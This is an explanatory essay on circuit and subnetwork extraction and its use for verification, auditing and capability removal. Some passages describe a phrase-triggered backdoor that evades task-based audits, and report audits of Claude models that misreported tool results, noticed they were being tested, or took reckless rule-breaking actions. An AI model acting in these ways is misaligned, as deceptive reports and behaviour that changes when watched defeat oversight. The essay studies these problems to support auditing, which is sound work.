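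The same tendency may explain a recent result that seems to show the opposite. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) trained masks on a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards one of several species. All the tasks shared about 98% of the weights in use, and just 1.45% were used by only one task. Most of these connected the inputs that name the target species to the next layer. Since the tasks have the same sensors and controls, the network evidently learned one way of steering and a set of labels, so it has no separate part for finding crabs that could be extracted. However, the masks removed only a third of the weights, and such light pruning makes a large overlap likely.

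In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for subnetworks that handle parts of a single skill. They trained image networks, only on whole rules, to find which of four pictures broke a rule such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". They then trained a mask to find a subnetwork for "inside". This subnetwork was usually better at detecting "inside" than "touching", and deleting it usually harmed the full network's detection of "inside" more than its detection of "touching". The language model BERT-Small showed a similar pattern on rules of grammar, more reliably when it started from pretrained weights.

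The separation was often incomplete. In networks that had to check both contact and the number of shapes, contact seemed to have a small part of its own, while number was spread more widely. Lepori and colleagues also ran their search on networks with random weights, and some of the results did not differ significantly from those for trained networks. In those cases, the mask search may have created the separation.

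### Combining circuits for string edits

If skills are made of separable parts, combining those parts might produce a new skill. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this with a transformer of about 58 million weights that edits strings of symbols in ten ways. For each edit, they trained a mask over individual activations and replaced everything outside the mask with one stored average for all positions. The resulting circuits are standalone subnetworks by the definition used here.

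The circuit for copying a string was the smallest, and the other circuits contained most of it. The circuits for several other edits could also copy strings, which makes sense if those edits use copying as a step. But the circuits were not small, and the largest kept 39% of the activations.

Mondorf and colleagues combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that was in either circuit. One pair was the circuits for "repeat", which turns A B C into A B C A B C, and "reverse", which turns it into C B A. Neither circuit can do "echo", which gives A B C C, but the combination got 78% of echo problems right. The combination of "swap" and "reverse" got 33% right on an edit that moves the first symbol to the end.

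The combined repeat and reverse circuit is larger than either of its parts, so it may have performed echo by restoring enough of the model's own echo circuit, rather than by having each part supply one step. Combining circuits also weakened existing skills. The reverse circuit reversed strings correctly 96% of the time on its own, but only 45% when combined with the swap circuit. If the circuits were independent modules, adding swap should not have hurt reversal so much.

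### Grammar and reasoning

According to one influential but disputed view, a language network in the human brain handles grammar and word meaning, and other regions handle reasoning. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looked for a similar division in five language models with two to eight billion weights. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or giving the plural of an invented word. Another five tested reasoning and knowledge, including the Mary-and-John task and naming a country's capital. For each task, the researchers found the smallest circuit of connections that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

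Li and Subramani measured a median overlap of 0.11 between the circuit for a language-form task and the circuit for a reasoning or knowledge task. Two random circuits, each with 2% of the connections, would overlap by only about 0.01, so these circuits share more connections than chance would produce. But the language-form circuits overlapped only slightly more with each other, at 0.15, so they don't make up a single language region.

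A division did appear when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. As before, a circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1.

| Circuits tested on | Median score |
|---|---|
| Another language-form task | 0.11 |
| Another reasoning or knowledge task | 0.14 |
| A task from the other group | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

These scores are low even within a group, so a circuit for one grammar task does poorly on another. Still, when Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could do them, the five language-form tasks fell into one group. The grouping was clearer for circuits made of neurons or whole components.

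These results don't show that grammar could be cut out of the models. The tests used copied activations, so the circuits work only inside the full model. Every circuit also included all of the model's MLPs, which contain a large share of a transformer's weights, so extracting the whole components used for grammar would mean taking a large part of the model. The finding fits the specificity tests and the earlier suggestion that tasks share components but connect them differently.

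### Many circuits or one general algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end with two possible explanations for why large models are good at so many things. A model may have learned many circuits, each for a particular kind of task, or its abilities may all come from a single general algorithm.

If a network's skills rely on mostly separate circuits, a good enough method could copy the circuits for Python into a much smaller model that writes Python as well as the original. That model could lack most skills that writing Python doesn't depend on. If the skills instead share a general algorithm, a model equally good at Python would need most of that algorithm, so it would be nearly as large as the original and still good at other things. Making it smaller would weaken all its skills together.

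The results of randomly pruning Llama are consistent with both a general algorithm and separate circuits in superposition. If superposition spreads each circuit across many neurons, then deleting either random or carefully chosen neurons damages every circuit a little. The parity networks had this kind of overlap. They learned two unrelated families of skills and used some of the same neurons for both.

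A better test would measure what else the pruned models can do. Michaud and colleagues tested theirs only on Python. If a pruned model matched Llama on Python but could no longer answer questions about history and chemistry, that would be evidence for separate circuits, provided that Llama could still answer them after the same extra training on Python without pruning. Otherwise, the extra training may have caused the loss rather than the pruning.

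## Does extraction make a model easier to verify?

Somebody might be able to prove things about a small piece of a model, which is one reason to want one even if it has only a single narrow skill. Tests show how a network behaves on the inputs tested, whereas verification proves that the outputs stay within stated bounds for every input in a stated set. The set might contain a photograph of a bird and every version of it in which no pixel differs by more than 1/255 of the range from black to white. The bound might be that "bird" keeps the highest score. Nobody can try all the images in such a set, so a verifier calculates with ranges instead of single values.

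Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. The output equals x, so it also stays between 0 and 1. Bounding each term separately gives a valid but wider range, from 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 to 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, because it doesn't use the fact that all three terms depend on the same x. Splitting the input range in half and bounding each half separately narrows the result to between −0.5 and 1.5, and further splits narrow it more.

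The best verifiers use tighter bounds than these, but they also depend on splitting the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. Verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. Any proof they produce is valid, but they sometimes fail to prove a property that holds.

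The case for extraction goes like this:

1. Verifiers cope better with small networks than with large ones.
2. The extracted piece is much smaller than the model.
3. So extraction makes the model easier to verify.

The first two statements support a conclusion only about the piece. To draw one about the model, we also need to know that the piece's output and the model's output differ by at most δ on every input in the set. Then, if the piece's output stays between a and b, the model's output stays between a − δ and b + δ.

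Agreement between a subnetwork and the full model on a sample of prompts doesn't show that they agree on every prompt. Drori's circuits for matching a pronoun to a name did well on the prompts used for pruning, but many failed on sentences with two names of the same gender. In a compiled transformer, agreement on every prompt can follow from how the compiler built the weights, but in a trained model somebody has to prove it.

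### Proving that a circuit agrees with its model

Hadad and colleagues proved agreement between circuit and full model for four small image networks. They joined the full model and a copy of it, in which every part outside the circuit outputs zero, into one larger network where both halves receive the same image. A verifier then tried to prove that the two halves' scores for the right answer differ by at most δ for every image in a small region around each of three examples.

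Like ACDC, the search works back from the output and tries one removal at a time, but it makes a removal permanent only if the verifier can prove that the circuit still agrees with the model. For comparison, the team ran the same search with an ordinary test on the three images in place of the proof. They then checked whether the circuits from this sampling method agreed with the model over the whole region. The parts are neurons in the digit network and filters in the other three. (A filter is a small pattern detector that an image network applies at every position in the picture.)

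| Network | Parts | Circuit size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds / 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds / 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds / 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

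The search accepts no removal without a proof, so all of the proved circuits held over the region. More surprisingly, they had only a few more neurons or filters than the circuits that usually failed somewhere in it.

The regions are tiny, though, and the circuits grow when the regions do. With pixel changes of up to 0.005, the proved circuits for digits needed 14.5 of the 34 neurons on average. With changes of up to 0.05, they needed 28.8, and none of the sampled circuits held. In the taxiing network, doubling the region size given in the table produced circuits that kept 7.9 of the 8 filters on average. For these two networks, requiring agreement over a wider set of inputs soon made the argument's second statement false, because the circuits were no longer much smaller than the model. The circuits for photographs grew much less, from 18.0 to 19.2 of the 72 filters when the region more than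 doubled, so a larger network may have more parts it can do without.

The margins are also loose. The right answer's score could differ by up to 2 for digits and photographs, and by up to 5 for traffic signs. Since the proof covers only that score, it doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the model choose the same answer. Hadad and colleagues tried a more meaningful criterion on the digit network, requiring the right answer to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Sampled circuits then held in 73% of cases with only 5.2 neurons, while proved ones needed 12.0. So sampling is more reliable than the table suggests if we care only about the answer.

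### Proofs that cover the ablation values

The proofs so far set the removed parts to zero. Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against a range of ablation values. They again join the model and the circuit, but give them different images. The circuit processes a fixed example, while the full model processes any image from the region around it. The removed parts of the circuit take their values from the full model. The verifier has to show that the circuit's score stays close to the model's score on the example, whichever image supplied the values.

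Ordinary searches rarely produce circuits this stable. Depending on the network, 38% to 58% of the circuits passed when the search used zeros, and 33% to 63% passed when it used averages. The certified circuits all passed and were about the same size or smaller, but finding one for photographs took 90 minutes.

A third encoding combines the two guarantees by letting both the input and the ablation values vary. A circuit that passes this test is standalone within its region, because every available set of ablation values works for every input there, so somebody could store any one set as constants and delete the rest of the model. The team certified circuits of this kind only for the digit network, around one image at a time.

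### Four meanings of "smallest"

A circuit can agree with the model perfectly and still contain parts it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a circuit can be minimal, and the XOR network described earlier separates all four. (Its nodes are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂ and v₆ = 0, and a circuit works if its nodes combine to x₂.)

| Kind of minimal circuit | What it requires | Example |
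|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit shows why testing parts one by one can mislead. Since v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out, removing either alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which works.

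Stronger kinds of minimality take more checks, and each check here is a verification problem that may run for 45 seconds or more. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham introduced quasi-minimal circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), along with a fast way to find them, which Hadad and colleagues restate. The method lists the parts in some order and removes the first half. If the rest still works, it removes more, and if not, it restores some. It stops at a working circuit that would break if the next part on the list were removed. With 72 filters, this takes about 7 checks. Trying to remove each filter once takes 72. Repeating such passes until no single filter can be removed guarantees local minimality, but may take more than 2,600 checks. Finding the smallest circuit by trying every selection could take 2⁷² checks, or nearly five sextillion.

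A single pass can guarantee subset-minimality if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The XOR network doesn't have this property, because v₁ works alone but stops working when v₂ is added. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds for circuits with the combined guarantee under two conditions. The ablation values must come from a region that includes all the inputs, and every mixture of activations from different images in that region must be one that a single image could produce. The second condition is hard to meet because neurons that respond to the same image tend to vary together.

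When adding parts never breaks a working circuit, there is also a faster way to find the smallest one. Suppose the full model fails the test when A is removed, and also when B and C are removed together. Every working circuit must then contain A and at least one of B and C, so it must have at least two parts. The team searched the digit network for such critical groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of checks per image. The search gave a minimum size for each circuit, and some circuits from the single pass were exactly that size, which proves they were the smallest possible.

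### What the proof of agreement costs

The joined network contains the full model and a copy of the circuit, so to prove that the two agree, the verifier has to calculate ranges through both. If the model alone is too large to verify, the joined network will normally be too large as well. For a model that is small enough, we can usually verify the property we care about directly, without the circuit.

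Extraction could still save work for someone checking many properties over the same inputs, because a single proof that the subnetwork agrees with the full model on those inputs would serve for all of them. The difference between two similar networks may also be easier to bound than the output of either. But neither helps when the full model is far beyond what verifiers can handle.

Restricting the inputs to a finite list avoids some of the difficulty. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts a circuit for a task with a finite set of inputs and turns claims about it into a form that an automatic solver can check, such as the claim that the circuit is equivalent to the model when only a few candidate answers count. If the list of prompts is short, though, anyone can check that claim by running both the circuit and the model on every prompt. Running the model alone is enough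 to establish what it does on that list, so the circuit isn't needed for that, although it may help to explain why the model gives those answers.

The reduction in work is much clearer when the extracted piece replaces the full model. The proof then covers the program that actually runs, so nobody has to prove that the piece and the model agree. The quote-closing circuit in the weight-sparse model, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, is small enough to analyse by hand. But a proof about that circuit doesn't guarantee anything about the model it came from, and people who want to verify a large model usually want to keep using it.

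### How large a network verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared thirteen verifiers on standard problems. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Hadad and colleagues used, won. It solved all 18 problems on VGGNet16, an image network with 138 million weights, but 123 of 200 on two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 weights.

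The first statement of the argument is therefore only roughly true. How hard a network is to verify also depends on its design and on the set of inputs. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let only a single pixel change, while those for the transformers let every pixel change slightly. Attention also multiplies varying quantities together, which is harder to bound than ReLU. The transformers were simplified too, with two or three layers, three attention heads and no layer normalisation. However, their benchmark excluded images that a simple method could verify, so 123 of 200 is a success rate on the harder cases.

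A verifier called ACT solved all 200 transformer problems. This result needs some caution because the benchmark leaves out most images for which the property is false, so it would rarely reveal that a tool had falsely reported a proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Verification tools can fail even on networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. In a benchmark of such networks, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems. The organisers had deliberately chosen difficult problems from a pool of 60,000, and the same tool had run out of time on only 5% of that pool.

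For language models, it is also a problem to state which inputs the proof should cover. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all, so a practical proof needs a structured set of inputs, such as all strings that follow a certain grammar.

The alternative is to prove that a claim holds under small numerical changes to a particular input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for claims about where the attention heads in GPT-2 small's first two layers attend. In the second layer, with changes of up to 0.001, its method proved 47.9% of one type of claim, compared with 0.2% for a standard method. This is real progress on a model with 124 million weights, but it covers only two of the twelve layers and a few inputs. The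 proofs also don't extend to other sentences, because those differ from the original by whole words. Memory limits this approach too, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) tries to ease that limit by dividing the calculation among several graphics processors.

Most of the pieces researchers have cut from language models would be hard to verify by these standards. The smallest piece García-Carrasco and colleagues cut from GPT-2 small still has about 54 million weights, including its embeddings, and contains attention heads. But its prompts all follow one template, so testing it on every one would be a simpler way to find out what it does on them.

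### Shorter proofs about the whole model

Understanding a mechanism can also shorten a proof, even if the mechanism stays in the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Testing a model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, proves how accurate it is. They aimed to guarantee nearly the same accuracy with far less calculation.

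They first worked out how one of the models does the task. Its head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The other 150 models work in the same way.

One proof uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted average. In the input 12, 40, 7, 25, for example, the largest number is 40 and the last is 25. The head mixes the contributions of 12 and 7, and the mixture can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. So if the model is right on inputs that contain 40, 25 and at most one of the other two numbers, it must be right on this one. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the least favourable order. A still shorter proof also uses the rule that larger numbers get more attention, which lets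 it group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst case for them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule about larger numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Both proofs cover only average accuracy, so they don't identify the inputs on which a model might fail. But they apply to the complete model. They need no separate proof of agreement, because each step allows for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues describe this as ablating the unexplained parts with the values that do the most damage.

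That also makes the length and strength of a proof a measure of how good the explanation behind it is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge any account of a mechanism, and also credits later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. The 151 models provide some evidence for this. Proofs of a given type tended to guarantee higher accuracy for models whose attention more closely followed the single rule about larger numbers, though the relationship was loose.

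The main obstacle is small errors that the explanation doesn't cover. The attention pattern in these models comes from multiplying several matrices, and each is close to a much simpler matrix. If a proof replaces all of them with the simpler versions, it has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guarantees nothing useful. In another part of the model, a similar simplification guaranteed an average accuracy of 0.0003% with a crude bound on the error and 63% with a more careful one.

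Such errors could grow at every layer of a deeper model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and it also has MLPs and layer normalisation, which these transformers lack. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a trained network don't build up. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of assuming the worst, but the result would then lose its guarantee and no longer be a proof.

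## Does extraction help to audit a model?

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, so developers audit it instead. An audit is a search for unwanted behaviour or hidden mechanisms in a model that somebody is going to deploy. It may have to answer three questions:

1. How does the model do this task?
2. What will it do on inputs that nobody has tried?
3. Is there anything else in it?

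All three are about the full model, because that is what users will get. An extracted piece can answer them only indirectly.

### How the model does a task

An in-place circuit has the advantage that researchers measure it in the model they are auditing. A standalone subnetwork shows one way to do the task, which may not be the model's way. But an auditor can inspect every step of a standalone subnetwork, while an attribution graph has gaps where its error terms and attention patterns come from the full model. A standalone subnetwork is therefore a reasonable source of guesses about the mechanism, but auditors have to check those guesses inside the model.

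### A circuit that predicted new mistakes

The best case of a circuit predicting behaviour on new inputs is the bracket counter in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Because it averages a bracket signal over the text to tell nested lists from flat ones, the team predicted that long lists and stray brackets would mislead the full model, and they did. The final choice depends on an attention sink, a fixed alternative that a later head attends to unless the average is high enough. In the following illustration, with invented numbers, the later head responds when the average is above 0.15, and the model then closes the list with "]]" instead of "]":

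| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so that failure is unlikely to be specific to weight-sparse training. This doesn't show that dense models also average brackets, because long lists could cause errors in other ways. But the two kinds of model do have difficulty predicting similar tokens, since their losses on individual tokens are about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different random seeds.

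Extraction helped here by making the mechanism simple enough for a person to notice the averaging. A second attention layer seemed only to amplify the depth signal, so the team removed it by hand and scaled up the first layer's output to compensate. To check this, they replaced the second layer's contribution with a multiple of the first's. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, while deleting the contribution raised it by 0.004.

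The circuit was useful for choosing which lists to try on the model. Whether it could run alone mattered much less, because anyone can give the model a long list and see what it does, and the extracted circuit's answer would be weaker evidence.

### Carrying a finding over to a dense model

Developers deploy dense models, and weight-sparse models need far too much compute to replace them. The OpenAI team therefore trained sparse models to mirror an existing dense one and linked the two with what they call bridges. Each bridge sits before an attention layer or MLP and has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back.

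Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training penalises three things:

- errors in the converted activations, in either direction
- any change in the dense model's predictions when the sparse model takes over partway through
- any change when the sparse model starts and the dense model takes over.

Ideally, the model would still predict well with any mixture of sparse and dense blocks. A four-layer model has eight blocks, four of attention and four MLPs, so there are 256 mixtures. The team trained only on runs that switched once between sparse and dense blocks.

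To use a bridge, the researchers look for a channel in the sparse circuit that seems to represent something, such as which kind of quotation mark opened a string. They measure the difference in the channel's value between a double-quote prompt and the same prompt with a single quote. The bridge converts this difference into a change to the dense model's activations, which the researchers add while the dense model processes the double-quote prompt. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote.

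In a second test, the model had to put a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". Changing one channel made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

The team calls this work preliminary. It covers two hand-picked channels and one four-layer dense model. The tests show that the dense model responds to a particular change in its activations, but not that the steps before and after that point are the same in the sparse and dense models. An auditor would need to know that before trusting the sparse circuit's predictions about the dense model.

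### A graph that skips a step

Attribution graphs can be drawn for dense models directly, but the substitute model behind them may do the task differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, demonstrates this on a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d).

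The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. All the others are 0. The second layer has one neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only when both pairs differ. The network therefore needs two steps, and cutting the connection between its layers breaks it.

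The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but when training pushed it hard enough to use few features, it used none in the second layer. Eight first-layer features produced the outputs of both layers. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly. The other four detected a matching pair. A circuit drawn from this transcoder would show a lookup table instead of the two-step calculation. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can write only to their own layer's output, kept both steps.

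Training favours the shortcut because it penalises active features, and a feature that is already active can write to later layers with little extra penalty. In a longer account on the forum LessWrong, the researchers explain that this remains true when the penalty also includes the strength of what a feature writes. The penalty uses the length of all the feature's outputs taken together, so one feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers adds √4, or 2, to the penalty, while four separate features would add 4. They suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer instead. A commenter who tried this on another model saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers.

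In the comments below the post, Drori asked for inputs on which the transcoder's answers are wrong, since an unfaithful circuit matters mainly if it leads to false predictions. There are none among the 16 training inputs. The researchers replied that two different mechanisms can agree on every input, so correct predictions don't prove that a circuit is faithful. Both points matter for an audit because the lookup table misdescribes how the network works but correctly predicts its output on those 16 inputs. Nothing guarantees that its predictions would be correct on other inputs.

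The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. The researchers also compared the two kinds of transcoder on Gemma-2-2B, using the text of the MIT software licence, where the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or".

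The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 other prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The cross-layer graph contained no such features and suggested that the model had memorised the text.

An auditor with only the cross-layer graph might therefore expect the model to do badly on an unfamiliar licence. The researchers admit that they don't know the true mechanism and that the cross-layer version could be right, but the experiment with the made-up licence is a good reason to doubt that this version is complete.

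Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue more generally that it is hard to tell from a transcoder how a network will behave on other kinds of text, because the transcoder computes differently from the network it imitates. This is one reason they split up the network's own weights instead.

### Whether the model contains anything else

Extraction is least useful for finding something that nobody has thought to look for. Suppose a model's output is

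f(x) + t × g(x),

where f does the task properly, g does something harmful, and t is 1 if the prompt contains a certain phrase and 0 otherwise. An auditor who extracts a piece for the task will use ordinary prompts, on which t is always 0. Removing g then costs nothing, and any search for a small piece will remove it. The piece will agree with the model on every test prompt and contain no trace of g. A better search makes this worse, because it removes more of whatever the task doesn't need. A proof that the piece and the model agree would help only if it covered prompts with the phrase.

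An in-place circuit found on the same prompts would miss g too. But the full model is still running, so an auditor can record its activations on many other kinds of text and may notice something odd when the phrase appears.

It would be better to read mechanisms from the weights, without needing examples that trigger them. The OpenAI team hopes that weight-sparse models will eventually allow this. They are optimistic about the quote-closing circuit, which has few connections to the rest of the model. But they think the bracket counter would be hard to trace without examples of the task, and an auditor looking for a hidden mechanism would not have such examples.

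Parameter decomposition starts from all the weights instead of from one task, so it leaves no weights out. But the method learns which subcomponents matter from the text it processes. If g never affects the model's output on that text, nothing leads the method to give g a clear subcomponent of its own.

### Circuit methods in published audits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 4.6 describes an audit that used attribution graphs. Automated behavioural tests had found that the model sometimes misreported the results of software tools. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model claimed the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the auditors suspected a deliberate lie.

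The attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause. The model had already calculated 491 while reading the question. When it wrote its reply, a feature for "ends in 91", from that calculation, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92", from the tool's result.

The graph did not completely rule out deception. Deception features became active after the model had written the wrong report. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and it described that moment as "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the auditors had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message, its replies included "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the model had inserted the number without intending to deceive, but then registered that its report was misleading.

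Behavioural tests found the problem, and the graph helped to explain one instance of it. The explanation is useful because a habit of lying and a mix-up between two calculations may need different remedies. But it shows only how the model did something the auditors had already seen.

The same audit also used other methods to study how the model might behave outside the tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment because Opus 4.6 so often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore looked for directions in the model's activations that distinguish a test from an ordinary conversation, and suppressed them. Suppressing one of these directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. Suppressing random directions had much smaller effects. Rates of blackmail and research sabotage in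 separate tests stayed near zero.

The auditors compared which features became more or less active over the later stages of training, to look for problems without choosing a task first. They found nothing especially worrying. The same comparison on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had shown a sharp rise in features related to being tested. The auditors also monitored chosen features during training. Features for test awareness were active for a genuine reason in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. These transcripts led the auditors to several kinds of training exercise that triggered test awareness. This monitoring comes closest to a search for "anything else", but it can find only what the transcripts trigger.

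All these methods read, change or sample from the running model, and none uses an extracted subnetwork. They were also a small part of the case for releasing the model. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of seven headings under the claim that the model could not undermine its own assessment.

Developers have since relied on internal evidence more often. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic's tools found features for concealment and manipulation in Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to reach a user's goal, and that internal analyses indicated the model was aware of breaking the rules.

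An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the evidence connected awareness of being tested to something the model did, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that the company gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. This makes it hard to predict from the figure what the model will do when nobody is testing it.

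### Deploying the piece instead

All three questions are easier to answer if the developer deploys the extracted piece instead of the original model. How the original did the task no longer matters. Tests of the piece are tests of what users will get, and a harmful mechanism elsewhere in the original is gone, as long as the developer kept no part of it.

An extracted subnetwork still needs its own audit, because it can fail where the full model succeeds. Drori's pruned circuits predicted the wrong pronoun on sentences that the full model handled well. A subnetwork can also keep the full model's mistakes. The bracket counter, for example, would still close long lists wrongly after extraction.

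Size is the main difficulty. A person can read the whole quote-closing circuit, but it only chooses between two marks, and a few lines of ordinary code could do that more reliably. The translation models that Martin and colleagues cut from GPT-OSS-20B perform a task that would be hard to program by hand. But the smallest has 4.2 billion weights, so auditing it still means auditing a large language model, and its extra training could have introduced new problems. Deploying an extracted piece would be most attractive for a task that is too complicated for handwritten code but simple enough that people could read the whole piece. No piece extracted so far is a clear example.

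## Removing a capability by removing part of the network

Deploying a small extracted piece means giving up most of what a large model can do. Developers may prefer to keep the model and cut out one dangerous capability, such as expert knowledge of virology. But a model that no longer answers questions about viruses may still have the knowledge in its weights.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a strict standard for removal. Restoring the capability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. As a ratio, this is

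cost of restoring the capability ÷ cost of teaching it to a similar model that never had it.

A ratio close to 1 means the capability is gone, while a ratio close to 0 means it was only hidden. The standard matters most for open models, because anyone who has the weights can train them further. For models that users can reach only through a company's servers, the DeepMind paper counts any increase in the effort needed to restore the capability as progress.

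### The relearning test

To estimate this ratio, researchers train the edited model on a small amount of material about the removed subject and measure how quickly its performance returns. The return alone proves little because any model can learn, so the test also needs a comparison model that never trained on the subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines success through this comparison, in that the edited model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the forgotten data.

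Isolated facts allow a simpler test. Suppose a model has been edited to forget the birthplaces of 100 invented people. Researchers retrain it on 50 of them and ask about the other 50. A model that had never learned those birthplaces could only guess, so if the edited model gets them right, they must still have been in its weights. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes tests of this kind, and others that retrain the model on material unrelated to the forgotten facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that forgotten content tends to come back even after harmless training that doesn't include it.

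For a broad subject, learning one half does help with the other, so the comparison model is essential. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried several ways of removing biology. One was RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which further trains a fully trained model to scramble its internal activations on the unwanted subject. They then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens of biology to predict biology as well as an ordinary model again, while a model that had never trained on articles about biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed 92 million. The ratio for RMU is about 0.14, so most of the biology was still in the model.

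Developers can try to meet the standard by removing parts of a network in three ways, which depend on different assumptions:

| What the developer does | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Finds the part responsible for the capability in a trained model and deletes it | No other part can do the job, and the deleted part does nothing else that matters |
| Extracts the part for a wanted skill and discards everything else | The extracted part does not contain the unwanted capability |
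| Trains the model so that the capability forms in chosen weights, then deletes them | The labels on the training data are good enough |

### Deleting the responsible part

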